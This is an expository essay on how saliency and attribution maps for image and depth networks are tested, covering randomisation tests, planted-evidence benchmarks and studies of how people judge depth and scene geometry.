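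A network's maps can show edges even if the network has learned nothing about edges. In this example, a row of pixels is dark on the left and bright on the right. Each unit in a very small network adds the brightness of its own pixel to that of the pixel on its left, subtracts the brightness of the pixel on its right, and outputs the result, or zero if it is negative. The network's score is the sum of the outputs. The table covers six pixels in the middle of a longer row.

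| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unit before the cut-off at zero | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Derivative of the score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit is on where the image is uniformly dark or bright. Two units add each pixel and one subtracts it, so the derivative with respect to each pixel is 1. At the boundary, the third unit switches off, which changes the derivatives for nearby pixels. The gradient map therefore marks the edge even though the network is untrained and its weights are arbitrary.

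Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a picture and a filter of three by three weights $w_{kl}$:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

The value $a$ is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. A pixel's derivative depends only on which units around it are on, and that pattern changes where the picture changes. The proof covers a single layer, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. Guided backpropagation also sets negative derivatives to zero at every cut-off. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis from the same year which concluded that this procedure partly reconstructs the input picture.

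So in the map for the 4.2-metre prediction, the bright line along the foot of the wall may come from the photograph and the network's basic design. The viewer cannot rule this out by looking at the map.

### The objection that the task decides the outcome

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a method whose maps do not depend on the model is useless for finding the model's faults, but they dispute that the experiments showed guided backpropagation to be such a method. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit and a black background. A random network's map may well highlight the digit because that is where the picture varies, and a trained network's map should highlight it because it is the evidence for the answer. The two maps then match even if the method is sensitive to the model. ImageNet photographs, with one object near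 the middle, could cause a milder version of this problem.

They describe this as confounding. The task determines which model the experimenter trains and also which pictures the experimenter explains, so a comparison on a single task cannot isolate the model's effect on the map. Their corrected measure for a picture $x$ averages over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

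$S(x; M)$ is the map for picture $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original experiments are the case that includes only the tasks people normally use these pictures for.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the right saliency map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit pictures, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. For a third task, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the espresso's group of classes.

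Guided backpropagation did well on all of these. For the same picture, its map highlighted the added shape for one network and the digit for the other. For the espresso and baboon, it highlighted both halves with an untrained network and only the espresso with the trained one, even though the trained network was right only about 77% of the time. The plain gradient behaved the same way. But the evidence covers only two methods and only the scrambling of weights, and Yona and Greenfeld present it through example maps, which readers have to compare by eye.

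*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) concludes that a failed test shows that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's design is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. It doesn't prove that the method is insensitive to weights in general. This should hardly reassure someone looking at a guided-backpropagation map of a dog in the middle of a photograph. That is probably one of those combinations, and the map would look much the same for a network that had learned nothing.

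A pass is also less informative, since a method that passes on one task may fail on another. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that even a carefully conducted test is too weak to choose between methods, because the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass theirs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the weight test the bare minimum for a method. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, add that the test doesn't directly measure how good an explanation is for any real prediction, because the scrambled network is not the one in use.

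If scrambling a model's weights changes its maps, that shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way. Researchers still sometimes conclude more from this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling an image classifier's weights changed its maps a great deal, and suggests on that basis that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Planted evidence

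To test whether a map is true of the model, the experimenter must know what the model uses. One way to know is to plant a predictive feature in the training data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with snow behind the wolves. The experimenter then checks whether the map highlights that feature, or whether a person reading the map identifies it.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. In one version of the data, the word always named the object. In the others, they replaced some or all of the correct captions with random words. They trained four networks on different versions, then tested them on photographs without captions. A network should do well on this test only if it relied on the object rather than the caption.

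Unexpectedly, even the network trained with captions that were always correct did well on cabs without captions, so it had learned to recognise the vehicle itself. Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. To make a network depend on one feature, the experimenter has to make the others uninformative, as in the version where every caption was random.

In the human part of the study, 50 people recruited online looked at maps for two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random ones. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task they saw four photographs with their maps, rated from 1 to 10 how important the object and the caption each were to the model, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

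From the maps, people correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong one. For cabs, they thought the caption mattered more to the network trained with correct captions, although the test without captions indicated that the vehicle did. People were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not, so a person who consulted both would have had to know already which to believe.

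The experiment tests the map and its reader together, so it doesn't show which of them failed. Sharp black lettering has many edges, and it may have stood out in the maps for the reasons given above. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues rightly call their ground truth approximate. Good accuracy without captions proves that the network can classify images from the object alone, but it could still rely on the caption when there is one.

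### A benchmark with a known outline

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark, by Arras and colleagues, leaves less room for such doubts. A network answers questions about computer-generated pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the relevant object is the only tiny cyan sphere in the scene. The software also draws each picture a second time, with the lights off and a different colour for every object, which gives the sphere's outline to the pixel.

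The benchmark has 10,000 pictures with 3 to 10 objects each, and 39,761 simple questions of this kind. The experimenters compute the maps without altering the network or the pictures. Different questions about the same picture should produce different maps, so a method that outlines everything should do badly. It is less fair to expect different maps in ordinary classification. Arras and colleagues point out that a classifier detects the features of all its classes at once and separates them only in its last layer, so similar maps for "cat" and "dog" may partly reflect how the network works.

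They score maps by relevance mass accuracy, the share of a map's brightness on the object, and by a second measure:

$$\text{relevance rank accuracy} = \frac{\text{pixels on the object among the } K \text{ brightest}}{K}$$

$K$ is the number of pixels inside the object's outline. If the sphere covers 400 pixels, and 300 of the map's 400 brightest pixels are on it, the score is 0.75. The score counts these pixels without weighting them by brightness, so a single extreme value can't dominate it.

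Arras and colleagues compared ten methods on a network design that was among the best at these questions. In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a summary from his Berlin research institute, BIFOLD, Samek says that LRP was among the best performers. He is one of LRP's inventors, so a ranking from an unconnected group would carry more weight. The study also tried several variants of each method on the benchmark and reported the best. This tuning requires knowing what evidence the model uses, so a method may perform worse on models where that is unknown.

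The outline exactly marks the evidence that the question requires, but the network may also use other evidence. To decide whether a sphere is tiny, it might compare the sphere with its neighbours, which the outline excludes. More generally, a model may need a pixel that contains no information about the answer on its own. Suppose pixel A records a signal plus the brightness of the lighting, and pixel B records only the lighting. The best model computes A minus B to cancel the lighting. The gradient map correctly gives both pixels values of the same size, but if an experimenter marked only pixel A as evidence, this faithful map would get a relevance mass accuracy of 0.5.

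Choosing an outline is even harder for the benchmark's 100,000 complex questions. For "How many objects are left of the grey cube?", the outline could include the cube alone, the cube and everything left of it, or every object that the network has to check. Arras and colleagues use several alternative outlines because no single definition is right.

### From planted cases to one particular model

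A success rate on planted cases is useful for a new model only if the new model resembles the planted ones, and often it doesn't. Planted captions and spheres are compact and have clear borders, and the experimenter has usually made them the only useful evidence. A network trained on ordinary photographs may combine dozens of weak clues, some spread across the whole picture. Chaszczewicz warns that results on data with known evidence do not necessarily carry over to the data people care about.

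People's failures on easy cases are probably better evidence about harder cases than their successes are. If people can't tell from a map whether a network used a large caption or a cab, there is little reason to expect them to do better when the choice is between a shadow and a skirting board. If they can tell, they might still fail at the harder choice.

An experimenter can narrow the gap by planting evidence in the kind of pictures the model normally handles. Yona and Greenfeld suggest using such partly artificial tasks to choose a method for a specific purpose. But the network still has to learn the planted feature, and this training makes it somewhat different from the network that needed explaining.

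Researchers can instead use the original model to test what they infer from the map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that this was rarely done for game-playing networks. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers that had used attribution maps as evidence about such networks. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the network's behaviour, but only three of those had further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested at all. For example, one paper claimed that a network had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, without saying what observation would count against this.

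Atrey and colleagues give an example from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can hit the bricks from behind. A saliency map for a trained network was bright on the tunnel, which seemed to confirm a popular belief that such networks learn to aim at tunnels. The team then mirrored the bricks, so that the tunnel was on the other side, and in another version also mirrored the ball and paddle. The bright patch did not move with the tunnel. The network may have learned something about the original position, but not a general rule about tunnels. The team concludes that saliency maps are best used to find hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by experiment.

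### Models without planted evidence

Two recent studies tested maps of networks without planting evidence for the networks to use. In the brain-scan study by Akter and colleagues, extra training moved the maps onto the tumour and raised the share of brightness there from 11.17% to 18.01%, but did not consistently improve the perturbation scores. The extra training was meant to make the maps more consistent, but Akter and colleagues did not measure whether it had.

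Its results for separate tumour types are more revealing than the averages. The table gives the figures for the network without the extra training.

| | Glioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 95.78% | 94.87% |
| Brightest pixel on the tumour | 24.98% | 7.13% |
| Restoring pixels (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Removing pixels (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Removing regions (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.91 |

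A radiologist would reject most of the pituitary maps, yet they score far better on removal. That result would fit a network that relies on parts of the scan outside the tumour, but the poor restoring score would not. Perhaps the network stops predicting "pituitary" as soon as a scan is damaged anywhere, in which case almost any map would do well at removal and badly at restoring. A comparison with removing pixels in random order would help to settle this. Arras and colleagues recommend such a comparison for perturbation tests in general, but Akter and colleagues don't report one.

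In the other study, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson asked whether networks that predict people's judgements about equally well also have similar maps. They used 1,367 computer-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for authenticity. For each of six existing networks, they left the network unchanged and trained a small final part to predict the ratings, repeating the training ten times from different random starting points. The best predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.63. The highest correlation they could have expected was about 0.78, because neither the ratings nor the predictions were perfectly reproducible.

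Grad-CAM maps were very stable within one network design, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 across the ten versions. They were much less similar between designs. Maps made by covering small patches of the picture instead had an average correlation near zero between designs, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

The VGG networks also show that explanations can be stable even when a network's predictions have little to do with what is being judged. Their Grad-CAM maps had correlations of 0.99 across versions, as high as any in the study. But these networks mainly tracked image quality, and once Re Depaolini and Hasson accounted for image quality, the networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03). Some of the stability was also to be expected, because most of each network was identical in all ten versions.

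Networks of different designs can reach similar accuracy from different evidence, so their maps may disagree even when each is right about its own network. Because the maps disagree, one network's map can't be used to say what makes a picture look authentic to people. Grad-CAM had passed both randomisation tests, so passing them did not protect against this problem.

### When nobody knows the right answer

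Randomisation tests work the same way whether or not a person can make the prediction. An experimenter could scramble the weights of a depth network, or retrain it on photographs paired with the wrong depth maps, without having a view on which parts of a photograph should be evidence for 4.2 metres. The same is true for a network that predicts sex from a retinal photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) already applies both tests to networks that locate and name objects.

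Tests with planted evidence don't require people to judge the answer either, provided that the experimenter controls how the data are generated. Someone could add a small mark to retinal photographs, make it the only reliable clue to an invented label, and check whether the maps highlight it. If they don't, the method has failed on the relevant kind of image. Success would be reassuring, but it would show only that the method can locate a small mark, and the original network may use something quite different to predict sex.

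A map must pass a randomisation test to count as an explanation of what the network learned, but passing is far from sufficient. Suppose a programming mistake flips every map from left to right in a method that passes. Rank correlation compares each pixel in one map with the same pixel in the other, so flipping both maps leaves every score unchanged and the faulty method still passes. A mark planted on one side of the picture would expose the mistake. A photograph of a dog standing on the left would too, because the viewer would see the bright patch on empty grass. But in the map for the wall at 4.2 metres, the bright patch would move from one part of the room to another, and the viewer would probably find it just as plausible.

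## What people can and cannot see of depth and scene geometry

People looking at a photograph of a room can see that the wall is flat and stands behind the chair, even if they have no idea whether a depth network should rely on the chair or the door frame. They get some of this from the photograph and some from what they know about rooms, because much of the room's geometry can't be determined from the photograph alone.

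### One photograph, many scenes

In a simple camera, light travels in a straight line from each point in the scene, through the lens, to the picture. If a point is $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ metres in front of the camera, its position in the picture is

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Multiplying every distance in the scene by the same number $k$ gives $fkX/kZ$, which is the same position. The wall at 4.2 metres could therefore belong to a dolls' house at one-twelfth scale, photographed from 35 centimetres away. This is called scale ambiguity. Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, note that it can also affect a single object, since a drone in the sky may be small and close or large and far away.

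Changing the scale of the whole scene is only one of the changes that leave the picture the same. A pixel records the direction that light came from but not how far it travelled, so each point in the scene could move any distance along its own line of sight without changing the picture, if its colour and brightness in the picture stayed the same. For example, a photograph of a castle could look the same as a photograph of a flat print of the castle.

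The Ames room, which visitors look into through a peephole, relies on this freedom. Its designer starts with an ordinary rectangular room and moves the corners along the lines of sight from the peephole. If one back corner is moved twice as far away, the wall there has to be twice as tall. Visitors see the finished room as rectangular even though it is a trapezoid. When two people of equal height stand in the back corners, the nearer one looks much taller, because visitors assume that both are the same distance away.

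Wu and colleagues use the Ames room to question whether a photograph always has one correct depth map. If researchers marked the room's true trapezoidal shape as correct, they would favour models that also reconstruct trapezoids from photographs of real rectangular rooms. This argument is reasonable for models of rooms in general, but a robot that has to cross the Ames room needs its true shape. If the robot's depth network produced a rectangle, a person checking the depth map through the peephole would approve it, because the room would look rectangular to them too.

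### The bas-relief ambiguity

A bas-relief is a carving that rises only slightly from its background, yet can look fully rounded from the front. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, explain this effect and show that the underlying ambiguity affects objects of any shape. Let $f(x, y)$ now stand for the depth of an object's surface at position $(x, y)$ in the picture. Their generalized bas-relief transformation turns it into

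$$\bar{f}(x, y) = \lambda f(x, y) + \mu x + \nu y, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

The number $\lambda$ flattens the object if it is below 1 and stretches it if it is above 1, while $\mu$ and $\nu$ add a sideways and a vertical slant. For every picture of the original object, there is an identical picture of the transformed one under different lighting. The proof has four conditions:

- The lines of sight are parallel, which is nearly true for an object that is small compared with its distance from the camera.
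- The lights are far away, like the sun, and the viewer doesn't know their directions or strengths.
- The surface is matte (Lambertian), so that it looks equally bright from every direction and has no highlights.
- The albedo, which is the share of light that each point of the surface reflects, changes along with the shape.

A small patch of surface shows how the changes cancel out. Suppose the patch has slope $p$ and albedo $a$, and the light has a sideways component $s$ and a component $c$ along the line of sight. The brightness of the patch is then

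$$I = \frac{a\,(ps + c)}{\sqrt{1 + p^2}}.$$

| | Original | Flattened to half the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the patch, $p$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sideways component of the light, $s$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Component along the line of sight, $c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Albedo, $a$ | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Brightness, $I$ | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Doubling the sideways light offsets the halved slope in the numerator, and the darker surface offsets the change in the denominator. The same change of light works for every patch on the object, but the albedo must change by a different amount for each slope.

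Shadows don't resolve the ambiguity either, because under the transformed light they fall in the same places on both objects, whatever the material. Leonardo da Vinci complained that the shadows on a low relief lack the depth of those in a painting or on a sculpture in the round. Belhumeur and colleagues reply that he overlooked that the light can be moved until the shadows match.

The condition on albedo matters little for moderate changes in depth. Belhumeur and colleagues took a laser scan of a human head and scaled its depth by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 without changing the albedo. The differences between the frontal views were too small to reveal the shape, though the shading can reveal it when the depth is flattened tenfold.

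Small movements do little to reveal whether a head is flattened or stretched. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Belhumeur and colleagues show that turning the normal head by 5 degrees gives nearly the same picture as turning a flattened head by 7 degrees or a stretched one by 3.5. But a viewer who walks round to the side sees the difference immediately.

When two objects produce identical pictures, neither a person nor a network can tell them apart without outside knowledge, such as what heads usually look like. The theorem doesn't fully apply to photographs of rooms, because they have strong perspective and the rooms are often lit by nearby lamps. But the errors people make about rooms have almost the same mathematical form as the ambiguity in the theorem.

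### Distances in metres

Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, asked 898 people to judge distances in indoor photographs and kept the answers of 742. The photographs were the 654 test images from NYU Depth V2, a standard collection with true distances measured by a depth camera. Each photograph had eight marked points, and participants gave the distance to each in metres, four points at a time.

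Even after averaging over about nine people, the typical error was 1.26 metres (root mean square), and the judgements had a correlation of 0.674 with the true distances. The curve that fitted them best was

$$z_{\text{judged}} \approx 2.37\, z^{0.543} - 0.808.$$

| True distance | Judged distance on this curve |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1.6 metres |
| 2 metres | 2.6 metres |
| 4.2 metres | 4.4 metres |
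| 8 metres | 6.5 metres |

People overestimate short distances and underestimate long ones, and for a wall at 4.2 metres they are about right on average. But the curve explains less than half of the variation in their answers, because the errors also depend on the photograph. Kubota and Fukiage therefore fitted a second formula to each photograph separately:

$$z_{\text{judged}} \approx a_z z^{\gamma} + a_x p_x + a_y p_y + b$$

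Here $\gamma$ is the exponent of the overall curve, and $p_x$ and $p_y$ are a point's horizontal and vertical positions, each running from −1 to 1 across the photograph. Apart from the exponent and the constant $b$, the formula is the generalized bas-relief transformation, with $a_z$ as the flattening and $a_x$ and $a_y$ as the slants. The formula explains 98.5% of the variation. The vertical slant means that people judge a point at the bottom edge of the photograph to be over four metres closer than a point at the top edge that is at the same true distance.

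The figure of 98.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the formula has four adjustable numbers for only eight points in each photograph. Kubota and Fukiage acknowledge the risk of overfitting. They also fitted the formula to judgements from half of the participants, and it matched the other half's errors about as well as people's errors match each other. This shows that people share the distortions, but because both halves judged the same eight points, it doesn't test whether the formula would predict judgements of other points.

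Participants also misjudged which of two points was farther away in 25.4% of pairs. The fitted distortion accounts for most of these mistakes, leaving an error rate of 3.5%, lower than for any of the 31 networks in the same analysis. A viewer may therefore understand the layout of a room quite well while seeing it as slanted and squashed.

### Agreement on the same errors

Two groups of observers can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistakes. To separate the two, Kubota and Fukiage used a partial correlation, which removes whatever the true distances explain:

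$$r_{12|t} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1t}\, r_{2t}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1t}^2)(1 - r_{2t}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two groups, and $r_{1t}$ and $r_{2t}$ are each group's correlation with the truth. In the indoor study these were 0.895, 0.674 and 0.674, which gives $(0.895 - 0.454)/(1 - 0.454)$, or about 0.81. If people's errors had been purely random, the result would have been close to zero.

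This is the agreement between averages of about nine people. Agreement between individuals was 0.508, so one viewer checking a depth map adds a good deal of personal error to the errors that everyone shares.

Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 16 points in each of 652 outdoor and 654 indoor photographs. The outdoor photographs came from KITTI, a collection of street scenes photographed from a car carrying a laser scanner. After excluding people whose estimates correlated poorly with the group's median, they had 1,547 participants for KITTI and 1,483 for NYU. They also stretched and shifted the answers for each photograph to fit the true distances as closely as possible, so errors in overall scale no longer counted.

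The partial correlation between random halves of the participants was 0.887 outdoors and 0.923 indoors. Half a group gives a noisier average than a whole one, and correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1 + r)$, raises the figures to 0.940 and 0.960. Excluding people who disagree with the group could inflate such figures, but in the earlier study the partial correlation was 0.808 with or without similar screening.

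Agreement among observers does not show that they are right. Twenty people who approve the same depth map may all be seeing the bottom of the picture as too close. Similarly, people who share an expectation about the evidence will approve the same attribution maps whether or not the expectation is correct.

Kubota and Fukiage also compared the participants' errors with those of 69 depth networks. Most networks made somewhat human-like errors, but none agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. In both collections, the networks that most resembled people had intermediate accuracy. The most accurate networks instead resembled each other, despite differences in design and training.

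The earlier study had partly found the opposite. The more accurate of its 64 networks tended to share more of people's slants and other distortions. For the errors as a whole, however, accuracy and similarity to people were only weakly related, with a hint that similarity peaked at intermediate accuracy. Kubota and Fukiage report in a 2026 talk, *Benchmarking Human and DNN Biases in Monocular Depth Estimation*, that similarity rises with accuracy up to about the human level and then falls. This pattern would reconcile most of the results.

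If the pattern holds, a viewer who chooses the depth map closest to their own impression will sometimes prefer a middling network to the best one. Kubota and Fukiage warn that networks may reproduce human errors while relying on different visual cues. The correlation between networks' human-likeness scores on indoor and outdoor scenes was also only 0.28.

### Errors that people see and standard metrics miss

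People can still be better judges of a depth map than the formulas that researchers normally use. A common one is the absolute relative error, or AbsRel, which compares the predicted depth $\hat{z}_i$ with the true depth $z_i$ at each of $n$ pixels:

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \frac{|z_i - \hat{z}_i|}{z_i}$$

Suppose one model predicts the wall at 4.2 metres with ripples up to 4 centimetres deep, and another predicts a perfectly flat wall but makes the whole room 10% too large. The first has an AbsRel of at most 0.01 on the wall, and the second has 0.10. But most people would reject the rippled wall and might not notice that the room is too large.

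Wu and colleagues tested this kind of disagreement with 95 computer-generated scenes, 56 indoors and 39 in nature. They distorted the true depth maps in several ways and by varying amounts. For each of 315 depth maps, people looked at the picture and the map and said whether the depth was correct. If people are sensitive to a type of distortion, their rejections rise quickly as it gets stronger.

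To compare people with a metric, Wu and colleagues use what they call an exchange rate. If $A(x)$ is the metric's error for a distortion of intensity $x$, and $H(x)$ is the corresponding rate of human rejection, the exchange rate is

$$R = \frac{A'(0)}{H'(0)},$$

the ratio of how fast the two rise as the distortion begins. A single rate means little, because it depends on the metric's units. The useful comparison is between distortions. In the table, people have a value of 1 for every distortion, and a low value means that the metric gives that distortion less weight than people do.

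| | Fine bumps | Broad bumps | Stretched or flattened depth | Blurred object boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsRel | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| AbsRel after stretching and shifting the depth to fit | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Boundary F1, a score for sharp object edges | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.41 | 0.99 |
| People | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By this measure, every standard metric in the study gave far too little weight to bumps on smooth surfaces. The zero in the second row instead comes from affine alignment, which means stretching and shifting a predicted depth map to fit the true depths before scoring it. Researchers often do this because of ambiguities such as scale. After alignment, a room that a model has flattened to a fifth of its depth gets a perfect score, even though people notice that its shape is wrong.

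This seems to conflict with Kubota and Fukiage's finding that people themselves distort depth in much the same way. The different displays probably explain this. Kubota and Fukiage showed participants only a photograph, while Wu and colleagues also showed the people judging depth maps the predicted surface from new angles, which can reveal flattened depth, as it does with a bas-relief.

Researchers often display a depth map as a heatmap, in which colour stands for distance, or as a point cloud coloured from the original photograph. The coloured point cloud can hide errors. A rippled surface looks flat when it is coloured with a photograph of a flat wall, because the photograph already contains the flat wall's shading. Video games use the same effect to make flat surfaces look detailed.

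Wu and colleagues added two displays that avoid this. In textureless relighting, software builds a plain grey surface from the depth map and lights it from several directions in turn, because a single direction would leave parts of the surface in shadow. The shading comes from the predicted shape, so ripples in a wall appear as light and dark bands. Projected contours are lines drawn onto the surface along each of the three axes of space. They stay straight on a flat wall and bend wherever the wall does.

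People saw one type of display at a time, and a depth map counted as correct only if it passed in every type, which makes the test stricter than one based on a single display. Wu and colleagues also rejected work from anyone who got fewer than 14 of 20 test cases right. But the scenes were synthetic, and some combinations of distortion and intensity had as few as five scenes, so the exact values in the table are less certain than the large gap for bumps.

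They then built a metric with more human-like priorities. Its new component, RelNormal, compares the angle between two nearby patches of surface with the true angle, so a bump counts as an error even if the distances are nearly right. A weighted average of RelNormal and several existing metrics had a similarity of 0.97 to people's sensitivities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.81 for the best existing metric.

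Wu and colleagues consider human judgement a reasonable reference, without claiming it is a gold standard, because many generated images and 3D scenes are for people to look at, human vision is arguably the best general-purpose system for perceiving depth, and no method can always recover the physical scene from an ambiguous image. The last reason is persuasive for the Ames room but weaker where networks recover from a photograph what people don't. In Kubota and Fukiage's indoor study, networks trained on similar rooms were more accurate than people in almost all cases, so people's answers weren't the best obtainable from those photographs.

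### Shadows, reflections and perspective

A rippled wall looks wrong because people know that walls are flat. Some other geometric errors break rules that people don't apply by eye but can check with a ruler. In a scene with one lamp, a straight line from any point of a shadow through the point that casts it leads to the lamp, so these lines must all meet at one point when drawn on the photograph. The lines that join objects to their reflections in a flat mirror are parallel in space, so in the photograph they must either meet at one point or stay parallel.

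People are bad at spotting errors in scene geometry by eye. Farid and Bravo (2010), in *Image Forensic Analyses that Elude the Human Visual System*, showed people scenes with inconsistent shadows, reflections and perspective, and concluded that the visual system is remarkably poor at detecting such errors. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019), in *Can People Detect Errors in Shadows and Reflections?*, ran seven experiments on doctored scenes. People did better when the shadow or reflection was further from its correct place, but still performed poorly overall.

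These experiments concern the geometry of the photograph, whereas Wu and colleagues studied the geometry of a predicted surface. Together, the studies suggest that people are good at noticing when a familiar surface has the wrong shape but not at checking whether distant parts of a scene are consistent with each other. If a depth network's attribution map highlights a shadow, a viewer may agree that shadows are informative but be unable to tell whether this one is in the right place.

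### Measuring which evidence people use

A person can reject a depth map with a rippled wall by knowing what shape the wall should have, without knowing which parts of the photograph show how far away it is. Wu and colleagues had no reason to ask about those parts. Checking an attribution map by eye requires knowing which parts they are, so skill at judging depth maps doesn't qualify people to judge explanations of them.

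Asking people what they rely on wouldn't settle the matter, because they have no direct view of how they arrive at a distance. Vision scientists treat it as a question for experiments. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, describe perceived depth as roughly a weighted average of the estimates from separate depth cues, which are properties of an image that carry information about distance. For two cues with estimates $d_1$ and $d_2$, the average is

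$$\hat{d} = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_i$ measures how much the estimate from cue $i$ varies, so more reliable cues get more weight. If the estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, these weights minimize the variance of the combined estimate, which is $w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2$.

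Suppose the texture of a room's floor suggests that the wall is 4 metres away, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, and the perspective suggests 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The inverse variances are 6.25 and 1.56, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 4.2 metres. Its standard deviation is 0.36 metres, slightly smaller than for texture alone.

An experimenter can measure the weights by making the cues disagree slightly. If changing only the texture increases the distance it indicates by 0.5 metres, and an observer's judged distance increases by 0.4 metres, the weight of texture is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The experimenter can also measure how reliable each cue is on its own, calculate the ideal weights from that, and compare them with the observer's. The observer doesn't have to say what they looked at, and might sincerely report that they went by the perspective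 even though texture had a weight of 0.8.

The weighted average is a useful but probably incomplete model. *On Human-like Biases in Convolutional Neural Networks for the Perception of Slant* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that adding cues makes people see more depth without necessarily making them more accurate. An average always lies between the estimates that go into it, so the simple model doesn't predict a general increase. It could still be right if the flatness of the screen acts as another cue that loses weight as others are added.

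Earlier experiments, which Wang and colleagues summarise, also found biases within a single cue. When texture is the only guide to a surface's slant, people see more slant if the pattern is regular, if the surface bulges towards them, or if it fills a wider field of view. Wang and colleagues trained networks on computer-generated surfaces with polka dots to see whether the networks would have the same biases. Networks that had only learned to reproduce the pictures showed the biases, but networks trained on the correct slants did not. Wang and colleagues caution that the similarity is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

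In most photographs the depth cues roughly agree, so we can't infer from an observer's answer how much weight they gave each cue. If texture and perspective both indicate that a wall is 4.2 metres away, an observer who uses only texture will answer 4.2, and so will one who uses only perspective. A viewer and a depth network could therefore agree about the wall in thousands of ordinary rooms while relying on different parts of the picture. The difference would appear only when someone changed one cue and left the other alone.

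## Attribution maps for depth networks and the test of removing pixels

Two depth networks can predict the same distance for a wall while relying on different parts of the photograph, and an attribution map is supposed to reveal the difference. When a classifier labels a photograph "dog", a viewer can check the map by comparing it with the dog. Depth networks are harder to check, partly because someone must first choose which of the network's outputs the map should explain.

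### Choosing a number to explain

A depth network can produce 307,200 distances for a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, one for each pixel. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, concluded that gradient methods can't be applied directly to depth networks for this reason. Cirillo and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the mean depth. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *XD-RCDepth*, do the same for a network that combines camera and radar data. They find that the mean is a "stable scalar" that produces smoother maps, and leave the comparison with other choices to future work.

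The mean can hide the most important pixels. Take a tiny network with two input pixels and two outputs, the distance to a chair and the distance to the wall behind it:

$$d_{\text{chair}} = 2 + x_1 - 3x_2, \qquad d_{\text{wall}} = 4 + x_1 + 3x_2$$

The mean of the two distances is $3 + x_1$, so a gradient map of the mean has the value 1 at the first pixel and 0 at the second. Yet the second pixel has three times as much influence on each distance as the first. It changes the distances to the chair and the wall in opposite directions, so the two effects cancel in the mean. A gradient map of the wall's distance alone has the values 1 and 3. Both maps are correct, but the first explains the mean and the second explains only the wall's distance.

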